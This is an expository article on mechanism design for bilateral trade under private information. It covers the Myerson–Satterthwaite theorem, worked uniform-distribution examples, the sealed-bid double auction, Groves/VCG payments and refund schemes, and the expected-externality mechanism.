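# Mechanisms that make efficient trade possible under private information

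## Why private information can block an efficient trade

Bilateral trade is the sale of a good by its owner to a single possible buyer. Economists study it as part of mechanism design, which examines how rules of exchange work when participants have private information. In the basic problem, each party knows what the good is worth to itself but not to the other. If the buyer values the good more than the seller does, a sale at any price between their two values benefits both. But the buyer can pay less by claiming a low value, and the seller can receive more by claiming a high one. When both misstate their values this way, a sale that would have benefited both can fail.

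In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that, under broad conditions, no bargaining rules can guarantee every worthwhile sale if both parties are free to stay out and no outsider puts in money. Economists have designed mechanisms that reach full efficiency by dropping one or another of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem's assumptions.

### Types, mechanisms and the revelation principle

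The buyer values the good at b and the seller values it at s. A party's type is its private information, which here is just its valuation. Neither party knows the other's type, but both parties and the designer of the rules hold the same beliefs about how likely each value is (a common prior). Utility is quasilinear, so a buyer who buys the good for x gains b − x and a seller who sells it for x gains x − s. Neither wealth nor attitude to risk changes these gains.

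A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what the parties do into a decision about the good and a payment. Haggling against a deadline is a mechanism, and so is an exchange of sealed bids. People could devise endless others, but the revelation principle lets us prove that none of them works by studying only direct mechanisms, in which the parties simply report their valuations and do best to report them truthfully. For any bargaining game and any equilibrium of it (a pair of strategies, each of which is best against the other), a coordinator could ask each party to report its valuation in confidence, work out what the two would have done in the equilibrium with those valuations, and carry out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as though its valuation were different, so the original strategies would not have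 been an equilibrium. Every equilibrium outcome of every game is therefore also the outcome of a direct mechanism. Two functions describe such a mechanism completely: the probability p(s, b) that the good changes hands, and the payment x(s, b) from buyer to seller.

### What an ideal mechanism would have to do

Trade is efficient if the buyer gets the good whenever the buyer's value, b, exceeds the seller's value, s, and the seller keeps it whenever s exceeds b.

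A mechanism is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is each party's best choice. In the Bayesian version, truthful reporting only has to be best on average, assuming the other party is truthful. The stricter dominant-strategy version requires it to be best whatever the other party reports. Myerson and Satterthwaite require only the Bayesian version, which makes their negative result stronger than one that requires dominant strategies.

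Participation is voluntary if no party expects to do worse than by staying out, and that expectation depends on what the party knows. Ex ante, the parties have not yet learned their own types. At the interim stage, each knows its own type but not the other's. Ex post, both types are known. The theorem concerns interim participation, which requires every type of buyer and seller to expect a gain of at least zero, given its own valuation. A party may still regret the deal ex post.

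Budget balance, finally, means that the payments sum to zero, so that what the buyer pays is what the seller receives.

Any three of these four conditions can hold together. A rule that forbids all trade meets every condition except efficiency. If both parties were certain to be honest, they could trade at the midpoint of their valuations. Groves payments make honesty a dominant strategy and trade efficient, but they run a deficit. The mechanism that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published in 1979 achieves efficiency without a subsidy, but some types expect to lose by taking part.

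### The theorem and the reason for it

The theorem covers a single trade between one buyer and one seller, who owns the whole good. Each party alone knows its own valuation and would not revise it on learning the other's. The valuations are statistically independent, each has positive probability density throughout an interval, and the two intervals overlap. Under these conditions, and with quasilinear utility, no mechanism is simultaneously efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible, voluntary at the interim stage and budget balanced.

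The proof turns on what it costs to keep people honest. Compare a buyer whose valuation is 0.60 with one whose valuation is 0.59. The buyer at 0.60 can always report 0.59. It would then get the good just as often as the other buyer, and pay just as much on average, but would enjoy 0.01 more each time it got the good. Truthful reporting must therefore leave it better off than the buyer at 0.59 by at least 0.01 times the probability with which that buyer trades. Adding up such steps from the lowest possible valuation b₀ gives

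U(b) = U(b₀) + ∫ P(t) dt, with t running from b₀ to b,

where U is the buyer's expected gain and P(t) is the probability that a buyer of valuation t gets the good. The integral is the buyer's information rent, the gain that it must keep so that it does not misreport. The seller's rent builds up in the opposite direction, from the highest valuation downwards, because sellers are tempted to exaggerate. The lowest buyer and the highest seller are the worst-off types: if they are willing to take part, so is everyone else.

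The formula for these rents does not include prices. The rule for who gets the good therefore determines the rents, and changing the payments cannot reduce them.

G(t) is the probability that the seller's valuation is below t, and F(t) is the probability that the buyer's is. If trade is efficient, a buyer with valuation t trades with probability G(t), and a seller with valuation t trades with probability 1 − F(t). A buyer collects the slice of rent at t only if its valuation is above t, so the buyer's average rent is the integral of G(t)(1 − F(t)) over the buyer's range. The seller's average rent is the integral of the same expression over the seller's range.

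The gains from trade have the same form. When a sale is worthwhile, b − s is the length of the stretch of prices between s and b. A given price t falls inside that stretch with probability G(t)(1 − F(t)), so the expected gains are the integral of this expression over all prices. A price that lies in both parties' ranges therefore counts once in the gains and twice in the rents. The rents exceed the gains by

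∫ G(t)(1 − F(t)) dt, taken over the overlap of the two ranges,

which is positive whenever the ranges overlap. This is also, as Myerson and Satterthwaite show, the smallest subsidy with which an outsider could make efficient trade possible.

### The uniform example

Suppose both valuations are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Efficient trade then yields expected gains of 1/6, which economists call the first best because these gains would be available if nobody had private information. A buyer with valuation b trades with probability b and must keep a rent of b²/2, which averages 1/6. The seller must also keep 1/6 on average. These rents total 1/3, so an outsider would have to contribute the missing 1/6, an amount equal to the expected gains from trade.

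Without that outsider, the gains from trade must cover both parties' rents. Under any trading rule in this example, the buyer's average rent equals the average of 1 − b, counting cases without trade as zero, and the seller's equals the average of s, calculated the same way. The gains cover these rents if and only if b − s averages at least 1/2 over the trades that take place, but under efficient trade it averages only 1/3. The parties must therefore give up some trades, and they lose least by giving up those with the smallest gap between the valuations. If they trade only when b − s is at least g, the average gap is (1 + 2g)/3, which reaches 1/2 when g is 1/4.

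The best rule thus allows trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This yields expected gains of 9/64, or 84% of the first best. These gains are the second best, meaning the most that any incentive-compatible, voluntary and unsubsidised mechanism can attain. The parties miss the least valuable 44% of worthwhile trades.

An ordinary-looking bargaining game reaches this limit. In the double auction of Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, the buyer and the seller submit sealed offers, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask they trade at the average of the two. To find an equilibrium, suppose that the seller's ask is a straight-line function of its valuation, starting at α for a seller who values the good at nothing. To the buyer the ask then looks uniformly distributed from α upwards. If the buyer raises its bid y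 slightly, it wins some extra trades at a price of about y, each worth b − y, but pays half of the increase on every trade it would have made anyway. The two effects cancel when

b − y = (y − α)/2, that is, y = (2/3)b + α/3.

The seller faces the mirror image of this problem. With the buyer's highest bid at 2/3 + α/3, its best ask is two thirds of s plus one third of that highest bid. A seller with s = 0 must ask exactly α, so α = 2/9 + α/9, which gives α = 1/4. The strategies are then

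bid = (2/3)b + 1/12 and ask = (2/3)s + 1/4,

and the bid reaches the ask exactly when b − s is at least 1/4. A buyer at 0.9 and a seller at 0.3 bid 0.68 and ask 0.45, and trade at about 0.57. A buyer at 0.6 and a seller at 0.4 bid 0.48 and ask 0.52, and walk away from a gain of 0.2.

The buyer and seller each shade their offers by the right amount given what they know, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies that no other game would give the pair a larger combined gain on average. The game also has worse equilibria. If the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1, they never trade, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

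It also matters who runs the mechanism. Myerson and Satterthwaite work out what a profit-maximising broker would do if all trade had to go through the broker. In the uniform example, the broker allows trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which cuts the gains from trade to 1/12, half of the first best.

### How large the loss can be

A loss of 16% is specific to the uniform distribution. How large the loss can be for other distributions remained an open question for four decades, and until recently the best bounds placed the worst possible ratio of second best to first best between 0.317 and 0.736. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the second best is at least half of the first best for every pair of independent distributions, and that no larger fraction holds for all pairs. The same result holds if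 the mechanism may keep a surplus instead of balancing its budget exactly.

Their proof is long, but *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter one. It puts a price τ on each unit of the mechanism's deficit. Maximising the gains from trade minus this charge means trading on virtual valuations, which are true valuations corrected for the rents they create. Each choice of τ, together with similar charges on misreporting, gives an upper limit D on what any mechanism can achieve. The lowest such limit equals the second best, so it is enough to show that the first best never exceeds 2D.

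For this, Bergemann and colleagues write true valuations as averages of virtual valuations. In the uniform example, with τ very large, a buyer of valuation t has the virtual valuation 2t − 1, and the average of 2t − 1 over all t between b and 1 is exactly b. In general, a true valuation is the average of the virtual valuations at the types reached by a random process that runs for a random time. Because the parties may decline to trade when the surplus is negative, replacing an average with random draws can only raise the expected surplus, so the first best is at most the expected virtual surplus at the drawn types. This estimate is inflated because the draws make some types more frequent than they really are. If the process runs for independent times on the two sides, the inflation can be as large as (1 + τ)², which is too large to give the factor of one half. Bergemann and colleagues therefore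 pair a long run on the buyer's side with a short run on the seller's, which keeps the inflation below 2(1 + τ) and gives that factor.

Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, derived the same constant by another method, for markets in which many buyers and sellers pair off. The result now has three different proofs, all produced within a year, so an error in one of them would not necessarily overturn it.

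One half is a lower bound on the share of first-best gains that the second best achieves, and it is a poor forecast of the loss in an ordinary negotiation. Liu and colleagues approach this bound with distributions in which the seller's valuation is almost always close to 1 and the buyer's almost always close to 0, so trade is seldom worthwhile and the expected gains come from rare extreme types. The result also depends on the order in which they take the construction's two limits. If the order is reversed, the second best tends to the full first best.

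Small subsidies can substantially raise the share of first-best gains guaranteed in such worst cases. Bei and colleagues calculate that if an outsider covers an expected deficit of up to 1% of the first-best gains, the guaranteed share rises from 50% to at least 56.6%, and with 10% it rises to about 73.5%. But guaranteeing full efficiency for all distributions requires a subsidy as large as the first-best gains, which is also the amount required in the uniform example.

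All these figures assume that the designer knows the distributions, since the second-best rule depends on them in detail. A designer without that knowledge can still secure part of the gains. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that a posted price achieves at least half of the first-best gains when the seller's median valuation is below the buyer's. Hartline (2026), in the review *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, reports that picking one party at random to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer secures at least half of the second best. The revelation principle fails here because the party making the offer uses its own knowledge of the distribution, while no direct mechanism fixed in advance for all distributions guarantees any constant share of the second best.

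### Where the theorem stops

The proof depends on the overlap between the ranges. Suppose that the seller's valuation lies between 0 and 1 and the buyer's between 2 and 3. Trade is then always worthwhile, and a fixed price of 1.5 achieves it without either party reporting a valuation. In the integrals, the prices between 1 and 2 count toward the gains from trade but not toward either party's rent, so money is left over. If instead the seller always values the good more than the buyer does, the efficient rule is never to trade, and no payments are necessary.

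The assumption of continuous ranges matters too. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller values the good at 1 or 4 and the buyer at 0 or 3, each with probability one half. The only worthwhile trade is between the seller at 1 and the buyer at 3, and a fixed price of 2, which either party can refuse, produces that trade and no other. If the valuations can also fall anywhere in between, with any positive density, however small, full efficiency becomes impossible again. But when that density is small, the price of 2 still captures nearly all the gains from trade.

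Discrete types do not always make efficient trade possible. Manea and Maskin (2023), in *Withholding and damage in Bayesian trade mechanisms*, give an example in which the buyer's valuation is 1 or 4 and the seller's is 3 or some number between 0 and 1, again with equal probabilities. Suppose the seller's low valuation is 1/2. Trade is efficient in three of the four combinations, and the expected first-best gains are 5/4. A buyer with valuation 4 can pretend to have valuation 1 and still trade half the time, so the buyer must receive an expected gain of at least 3/2, or 3/4 on average over the buyer's two types. A seller with valuation 1/2 can pretend to have valuation 3 and also trade half the time, so the seller must receive at least 5/4, or 5/8 on average. These information rents total 11/8, which exceeds the available gains by 1/8. The shortfall disappears if the parties trade with probability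 4/5 instead of always when the buyer's valuation is 1 and the seller's is 1/2, which loses 2% of the first-best gains. Matsuo (1989) and Kos and Manea (2009) worked out exactly which discrete distributions permit efficient trade.

Other solutions change the assumptions about preferences or the number of traders. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a strong enough effect on how much they value the good. Efficiency is sometimes possible with several buyers, and the inefficiency vanishes as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow large. Garratt and Pycia trace this last result through a literature going back to 1985. The table pairs each assumption with a mechanism that does not need it.

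| Assumption of the theorem | What changes | Mechanism that uses the change |
|---|---|---|
| No outsider puts in money | A third party covers the deficit | Groves payments |
| Each party may stay out once it knows its type | The parties commit before they learn their types | Expected-externality mechanism |
| The seller owns the whole good | Each party owns a share | Auctions that dissolve a partnership |
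| The types are independent | Each type carries news about the other | Payments that depend on how one report fits the other |
| The parties trade once | They trade many times | Rules that link reports and payments across rounds |
| Utility is quasilinear | Risk aversion or wealth effects are strong | Trading rules fitted to those preferences |
| There is one buyer and one seller | Many traders take part on each side | Large double auctions |

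## Groves payments, their deficits and how far refunds help

If an outsider covers the deficit, a buyer and a seller can trade efficiently and truthful reporting can be a dominant strategy for both. In 1973, Theodore Groves published the payments that achieve this.

### How Groves payments work

Suppose that several parties must choose one of a number of outcomes, and that party i values outcome o at vᵢ(o). Each party reports a valuation rᵢ, and the rule selects the outcome o* with the highest total reported value. A Groves mechanism then gives party i the transfer

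tᵢ = Σ rⱼ(o*) − hᵢ, with the sum taken over every party j except i.

The charge hᵢ may depend on what the others report but never on i's own report. Party i therefore ends up with

vᵢ(o*) + Σ rⱼ(o*) − hᵢ.

Since i cannot influence hᵢ, its report affects its payoff only through the choice of o*. The best outcome for i maximises its own true value plus the others' reported values. If i reports truthfully, the rule maximises this same sum. A false report either leaves the outcome unchanged or replaces it with one that is no better for i. This holds whether or not the others are honest, and whatever i believes about them.

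VCG, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, is the version in which hᵢ equals the highest total value the others could reach without i. Each party then pays for the loss its presence causes the others, or receives the benefit it brings them.

In bilateral trade neither party can gain anything without the other, so both charges are zero. When the buyer's reported value b exceeds the seller's reported value s, the buyer pays s and the seller receives b. Suppose the seller reports 0.4. A buyer who values the good at 0.6 pays 0.4 for any report above 0.4, and would lose a gain of 0.2 by reporting less. A buyer who values the good at 0.3 could get it by reporting more than 0.4, but would pay 0.4 for it.

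Each party therefore receives the whole gain from trade, b − s, so an outsider has to put in an amount equal to that gain. In the uniform example the deficit averages 1/6, the smallest possible. Half the time there is no trade and no deficit, but when b = 1 and s = 0 the outsider pays 1. Repeating the trade does not by itself remove the deficit. In the repeated version that *Dynamic mechanism design* (2021) analyses, each period's deficit equals that period's gain from trade.

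### Why other payments do not solve the problem

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that every efficient mechanism with dominant strategies is a Groves mechanism, so the designer can choose only the charges hᵢ. Their proof allowed the parties any valuations. Holmstrom (1979) extended it to restricted sets of valuations, provided that one can move smoothly from any valuation in the set to any other. Without this condition, other mechanisms can work, such as the fixed price of 2 in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example with two possible valuations on each side.

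With continuous valuations, no choice of charges balances the budget in every case. Green and Laffont (1979) credit proofs of this, in various settings, to Hurwicz, to Walker and to their own earlier work. For bilateral trade a short calculation is enough. The buyer's charge can depend only on s and the seller's only on b, so a balanced budget requires

(b − s)⁺ = h_B(s) + h_S(b) for all b and s,

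where (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a buyer who may be at 0.8 or 0.4 and a seller who may be at 0.2 or 0.6. Pair 0.8 with 0.2 and 0.4 with 0.6, and the gains from trade add up to 0.6. Swap the sellers, and they add up to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Yet the same four charges apply under both pairings, so they cannot add up to both totals. Participation plays no part in this argument, so forcing the parties to take part would not help. A balanced budget requires a retreat from dominant strategies to the Bayesian version of truthfulness, as in the expected-externality mechanism, or some loss of efficiency.

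### Auctions and the refund of a surplus

Whether VCG produces a deficit or a surplus depends on whether the parties help or hinder one another. A buyer gives a seller the opportunity to trade, and VCG rewards the buyer for that. Bidders for a single object compete with one another, so VCG charges them. Suppose three housemates who jointly own a car bid 10, 8 and 5 for its use on Friday night. As in an ordinary second-price auction, the highest bidder gets the car and pays 8, because the second-highest bidder would otherwise have had it. If a seller collected the 8, no value would be lost. The housemates have no seller, so the money leaves the group, which keeps only 2 of the 10 that the car is worth to the winner.

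A refund preserves the incentive to bid honestly only if it does not depend on the recipient's own bid. Returning a third of the 8 to each housemate violates this condition, because the second-highest bidder could raise their bid from 8 to just under 10, still lose, and increase their refund from 2.67 to almost 3.33.

Bailey proposed refunds of this kind in 1997. Cavallo (2006), in *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*, based each party's refund on the revenue that is guaranteed whatever that party reports. In a single-object auction, this is the second-highest bid among the others, and each of the n bidders can safely receive 1/n of it. If the bids are 10, 8 and 5, the revenue is 8. The bidders at 10 and 8 each receive 5/3, and the bidder at 5 receives 8/3. The refunds total 6, which leaves 2. In general, the remainder is 2/n times the difference between the second- and third-highest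 bids, which tends to zero as the number of bidders grows. Bailey's scheme balances the budget on average but, as Cavallo points out, it can run a deficit in some decision problems.

The remainder still has to go to someone whose report did not affect it. Cavallo suggests that a group without a trusted centre could publicly destroy it. Cavallo also describes a scheme by Faltings that leaves some parties out of the decision and gives them the surplus. This balances the budget exactly, but the good may not reach the party who values it most.

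Better guarantees are possible when there are more than three bidders. Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, measured waste as the share of the efficient surplus that leaves the group, and looked for the refunds that minimise this share in the worst case. For one object and n bidders, the smallest possible worst-case loss is

(n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1).

This gives a worst-case loss of 2/3 for three bidders, 3/7 for four, 4/15 for five and under 2% for ten. Under Cavallo's rule the worst-case loss is 2/n, or 20% for ten bidders. With two bidders no refund is possible, and with three the two rules coincide. Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, independently found the same refunds and extended them to bidders who want several units and value each additional unit no more than the last.

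A rule with a good worst-case guarantee can waste more in ordinary cases. For four bidders, Moulin's rule refunds each one 2/7 of the second-highest bid among the others minus 1/7 of the third-highest. If a fourth housemate joins and bids 4, this rule returns 5 of the 8 collected and leaves 3, whereas Cavallo's leaves only 1.5. If the two lowest bids are 0 instead, Moulin's rule leaves about 3.4 and Cavallo's leaves 4. So neither rule is always better, although Cavallo had presented his as the best possible among anonymous mechanisms. According to *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2008), that optimality proof covers only rules in which a party's refund depends solely on the revenue that is certain regardless of that party's report, a class the paper describes as quite restrictive.

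How well refunds work also depends on what the parties are deciding. In Moulin's analysis of allocating identical objects among parties who each want one, the loss falls exponentially with the number of parties if there are objects for fewer than half of them. If there are objects for three quarters of them, at least two thirds of the surplus is lost in the worst case, however large the group, unless some parties can be made to accept a net loss. Guo and Conitzer show that no refund improves on plain VCG in the worst case when additional units can be worth more than earlier ones. Cavallo shows that if valuations are unrestricted, any party could submit a report that brings VCG revenue down to zero, so no safe refund exists.

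Refunds have been harder to design for public projects, such as a bridge that everyone will use if it is built, than for auctions. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (2026), one earlier mechanism achieves a worst-case efficiency ratio of only 0.102 in large groups, while the ratio for single-object auctions approaches 1. The paper also reports that Guo trained neural networks to design refunds, checked their worst cases exactly, and found that earlier estimates from random samples had been substantially too favourable.

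### Limiting a deficit

Refunds don't help a buyer and a seller, since VCG leaves no budget surplus to share between them. But the designer can use the charges hᵢ to control how large the deficit can get. *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) looks for the efficient mechanism with the smallest worst-case deficit, keeping truthful reporting as a dominant strategy but requiring voluntary participation only at the interim stage.

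If no party may lose ex post, a buyer who does not get the good cannot be charged, so the charges cannot be positive and cannot reduce VCG's deficits. If the no-loss requirement applies only at the interim stage, a charge only has to average zero or less over the other party's possible valuations. The outsider can then collect more in some cases and give it back in others, which can change the distribution of the deficit but leaves its average at 1/6.

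Le and colleagues' competitive pivot mechanism sets the charges with the help of a reference price. In the uniform example this is 1/2, the price at which supply would equal demand in a market with very many such buyers and sellers. On top of the VCG payment, the buyer pays the profit that the seller would have made by selling at 1/2, less the average of that profit, which is 1/8. The seller pays the gain that the buyer would have made by buying at 1/2, also less its average of 1/8. In symbols,

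h_B(s) = (1/2 − s)⁺ − 1/8 and h_S(b) = (b − 1/2)⁺ − 1/8.

Both charges average zero, so every type is still willing to take part. A buyer pays more when the seller turns out to have a low cost, which is good news for the buyer, and receives compensation when the cost is high. The deficit is now

(b − s)⁺ − (1/2 − s)⁺ − (b − 1/2)⁺ + 1/4.

When b is above 1/2 and s is below it, the reference price splits the gain from trade, b − s, into the two amounts that the parties pay back, and the deficit is 1/4. In every other case the two amounts add up to at least the gain from trade, so the deficit is at most 1/4.

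| Buyer's value | Seller's value | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Deficit | Deficit under VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.525 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 (no trade) | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 (no trade) | 0.175 | 0.125 | −0.05 | 0 |

The last two rows show the drawbacks of the lower ceiling. The outsider pays exactly 0.25 half the time, including some cases where no trade takes place. A buyer at 0.1 may have to pay 0.175 and get nothing. This buyer was willing to take part before the seller's report arrived but would now like to withdraw, so the mechanism needs a way to hold the buyer to the agreement.

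No other charges can bring the ceiling below 1/4. To see this, look only at the cases in which s = 1 − b, with b uniform between 0 and 1. Then s is uniform too, so each charge still averages at most zero. The gain from trade is (2b − 1)⁺, which averages 1/4. The deficit therefore averages at least 1/4 over these cases and must reach 1/4 in at least one of them. For general distributions, Le and colleagues show that the lowest possible ceiling is

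∫ min{1 − F(t), G(t)} dt,

which is the formula for the average deficit with the smaller of 1 − F(t) and G(t) in place of their product. This ceiling is also the gain from trade per buyer in the imaginary large market that sets the reference price.

The parties need no beliefs about each other to report truthfully, but their willingness to take part depends on beliefs, because the designer computes the two averages of 1/8 from the distributions. If sellers' costs are in fact lower than the designer supposed, buyers will on average pay more than they get back, and those with low valuations will stay out. The ceiling on the deficit holds for every pair of reports, even false ones that the parties have coordinated. A variant of the expected-externality mechanism always keeps the deficit at exactly 1/6, but truthful reporting is then no longer a dominant strategy.

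### More traders

With more than one buyer, a charge can depend on several reports, and the best charges become very complicated. Le and colleagues worked out the case of two buyers and one seller, all with uniform valuations, where the average deficit is again 1/6.

| Charges | Largest deficit |
|---|---|
| VCG | 1 |
| Competitive pivot: each report enters the charge separately | 0.333 |
| Charges based only on reports from the other side of the market | 0.303 |
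| Buyers' charges combine the other two reports; the seller's treats the buyers separately | 0.250 |
| Best possible | 0.240 |

The optimal charges follow a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, and Le and colleagues doubt that any institution would use them. But the simpler rule in the fourth row comes within about 4% of the optimum.

In a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the average total deficit does not vanish as the market grows. In the uniform case it rises from 1/6 with one pair towards 1/4. But the gains from trade grow in proportion to the number of pairs, so the deficit shrinks from 100% of the gains with one pair to about 1% with a hundred. The deficit also becomes easier to predict. With suitable charges, the gap between the largest and the average deficit falls exponentially when buyers and sellers have different median valuations. When the medians coincide,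 as in the uniform case, the gap can fall much more slowly, from 1/12 with one pair to about 0.03 with twenty-five.

### Who could pay

Green and Laffont treat the government or a planner as an additional participant that absorbs any surplus or deficit, and they judge efficiency for the group including that participant. Le and colleagues consider a regulated marketplace, procurement platform, public agency or clearing house that may be willing to cover a deficit, but only up to a limit. For such an operator, the ceiling on the deficit determines how much money to hold in reserve, and the average deficit determines what the scheme costs over time.

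An entry fee cannot recover the deficit once the parties know their valuations, because the worst-off types expect to gain nothing from taking part and any fee would drive them away. A fee agreed before the parties learn their valuations can reduce the deficit and sometimes eliminate it. If a deficit remains, a private subsidiser would need some separate benefit from the trades.

The subsidy's value to a public body depends on how much it adds to the gains from trade. In the uniform example, the second best gives the parties 9/64 without outside money, so a subsidy averaging 1/6 adds only 5/192, or about 0.026. The rest is a transfer to the buyer and the seller. If raising the money through taxes wastes more than about 16% of the sum raised, full efficiency costs society more than it adds.

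A smaller subsidy can still secure most of the gains from trade. Groves payments keep truthful reporting a dominant strategy even if the designer treats each trade as carrying an artificial cost, a generalisation that Le and colleagues also cover. If this cost is 1/8, the parties trade only when b − s is at least 1/8, with the buyer paying s + 1/8 and the seller receiving b − 1/8. The average subsidy falls from 0.167 to 0.064, and the parties obtain 96% of the first-best gains.

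## The expected-externality mechanism

Under Groves payments, each party's payment depends on everyone's reports, so making another party supply the money would distort that party's incentives. If the buyer's transfer depended only on the buyer's own report, the seller could finance it without influencing the amount. *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), constructed payments with this property. Kenneth Arrow published the same idea independently that year, as Krishna and Perry note in *Efficient Mechanism Design* (1998), and economists often call the result the AGV mechanism. It is also commonly called the expected-externality mechanism, from the term "expected-externality payments", which Pratt and Zeckhauser use in *Incentive-based Decentralization*. The mechanism's budget always balances, but honesty is now incentive compatible only in the Bayesian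 sense.

### The payments

As before, each party i reports a valuation rᵢ, and the rule selects the outcome o* with the highest total reported value. Let

gᵢ(rᵢ) = E[Σ vⱼ(o*)], with the sum taken over every party j except i,

where the average runs over the others' possible types and assumes that they report truthfully. This is the value that the others can expect to get from the decision when i reports rᵢ. Party i then receives

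tᵢ = gᵢ(rᵢ) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ gⱼ(rⱼ), with the sum again taken over every j except i.

Each party receives its own g, and the other n − 1 parties split the cost equally. If the values of g in a group of three are 6, 3 and 0, the transfers are 4.5, 0 and −4.5. The transfers sum to zero for all reports, including false ones. With two parties, the first receives g₁ − g₂ from the second.

### Why honesty pays on average

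Suppose that the others report truthfully. If party i reports rᵢ, it expects

E[vᵢ(o*)] + gᵢ(rᵢ) − constant = E[vᵢ(o*) + Σ vⱼ(o*)] − constant.

The constant is i's expected contribution to the others' transfers, which i's report cannot change. The last bracket contains the true total value of the decision. As with Groves payments, a truthful report from i maximises this total for every combination of the others' types, so it also maximises the average.

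The equation merges two averages into one, so both must use the same probabilities. The first average uses party i's beliefs given its true type. The second is part of the payment formula, which can depend only on the type i reports. If types are independent, i's true type doesn't affect its beliefs about the others, so both averages use the same probabilities. But if high-value buyers tend to meet high-cost sellers, a buyer who understates its value also misstates its beliefs, and the argument fails. Narahari (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanisms*, marks the two steps of the proof that rely on independence. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call the independence assumption "very restrictive" and show that with finitely many types a weaker condition on beliefs is enough, though with different payments.

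A common prior ensures that the formula contains the right beliefs. In d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's theorem, each party's g uses that party's own beliefs about the others, and everyone must know these beliefs. With one buyer and one seller, the two sets of beliefs always fit a single prior, because neither party's beliefs depend on its own type. In a group of three or more, the proof of honesty still holds even if two parties disagree about how likely a third party's types are.

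### The uniform example

When the buyer reports b, the seller gives up the good whenever its cost is below b. Counting cases without trade as zero, this costs the seller b²/2 on average. When the seller reports s, the buyer gets the good whenever its value is above s, which is worth (1 − s²)/2 on average. The buyer therefore pays the seller

(b² + 1 − s²)/2.

A buyer with value b who reports r gets the good with probability r and has an expected payoff of br − r²/2 minus a constant. This payoff is largest when the buyer reports truthfully (r = b). A seller with cost s who reports r has an expected payoff of −s(1 − r) − r²/2 plus a constant, which is also largest when the seller reports truthfully (r = s).

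When both parties report honestly, a buyer of value b expects a gain of b²/2 − 1/3 and a seller of cost s expects (1 − s)²/2 + 1/6. The worst-off buyer, at b = 0, expects to lose 1/3, and the worst-off seller, at s = 1, expects to gain 1/6, so their expected gains sum to −1/6. A fixed fee that one party pays the other regardless of the reports does not change incentives, but it does not change this sum either, so it cannot bring both of them up to zero.

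A fee of 1/4 from seller to buyer treats the two sides alike. The worst-off type on each side then expects to lose 1/12. Buyers with values below about 0.41 and sellers with costs above about 0.59 also expect a loss, so they would rather stay out. Their absence would distort the incentives of those who remain. A buyer who faces only sellers with costs up to 0.59 gains by exaggerating its value, because the payments are still calculated for costs up to 1. If the parties sign before learning their types, each expects to gain 1/12, so both agree.

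With this fee, the buyer pays 1/4 + (b² − s²)/2 whether or not the good changes hands. For example, at b = 0.4 and s = 0.5 there is no trade, but the buyer still pays about 0.2.

Other payments can reduce such transfers. In a companion paper, *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet describe every smooth mechanism that is efficient, balanced and Bayesian incentive compatible when types are independent. Each one adds to the basic transfers a set of adjustments that sum to zero, and no party can change the average of its own adjustment by changing its report. One of their mechanisms divides the actual gain from trade equally and then corrects the division according to how much gain each party's type would lead one to expect. In the uniform example the buyer ends up with

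(b − s)⁺/2 + b²/4 − (1 − s)²/4,

and the seller gets the rest of the gain. Every type has the same expected payoff as under the basic payments with the 1/4 fee, but the individual payments differ.

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Buyer pays, basic version with fee | Buyer pays, equal-division version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 (no trade) | 0.205 | 0.0225 |
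| 0.1 | 0.2 (no trade) | 0.235 | 0.1575 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 (no trade) | −0.15 | 0 |

In the second row, the seller must give up a good worth 0.4 to them for 0.35 under the basic version, while each party gets half of the gain under the equal-division version. But no adjustment can confine payments to the cases with trade. If one did, a buyer who values the good at 0 and a seller who values it at 1 would never trade or pay, so they would break even. Every other type would then be willing to take part, which Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out.

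Even a party that expects to gain can lose once all types are known. In one example from d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's companion paper, a party expects to gain 8.6 before learning the other's type, but then pays 43 for a decision worth 30 to it and loses 13. The paper leaves open whether some balanced and efficient mechanism could satisfy interim participation in general.

### When fixed fees can satisfy every worst-off type

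The answer depends on one number for each party. Williams (1999), in *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms*, shows that every such mechanism gives each type the same expected payoff as some Groves mechanism. Since Groves payments leave each party with the whole surplus minus a charge, party i's expected payoff is

Wᵢ(type) − cᵢ,

where Wᵢ is the total surplus to be expected given i's type and cᵢ is a constant. Once trade is efficient, the designer controls only these constants.

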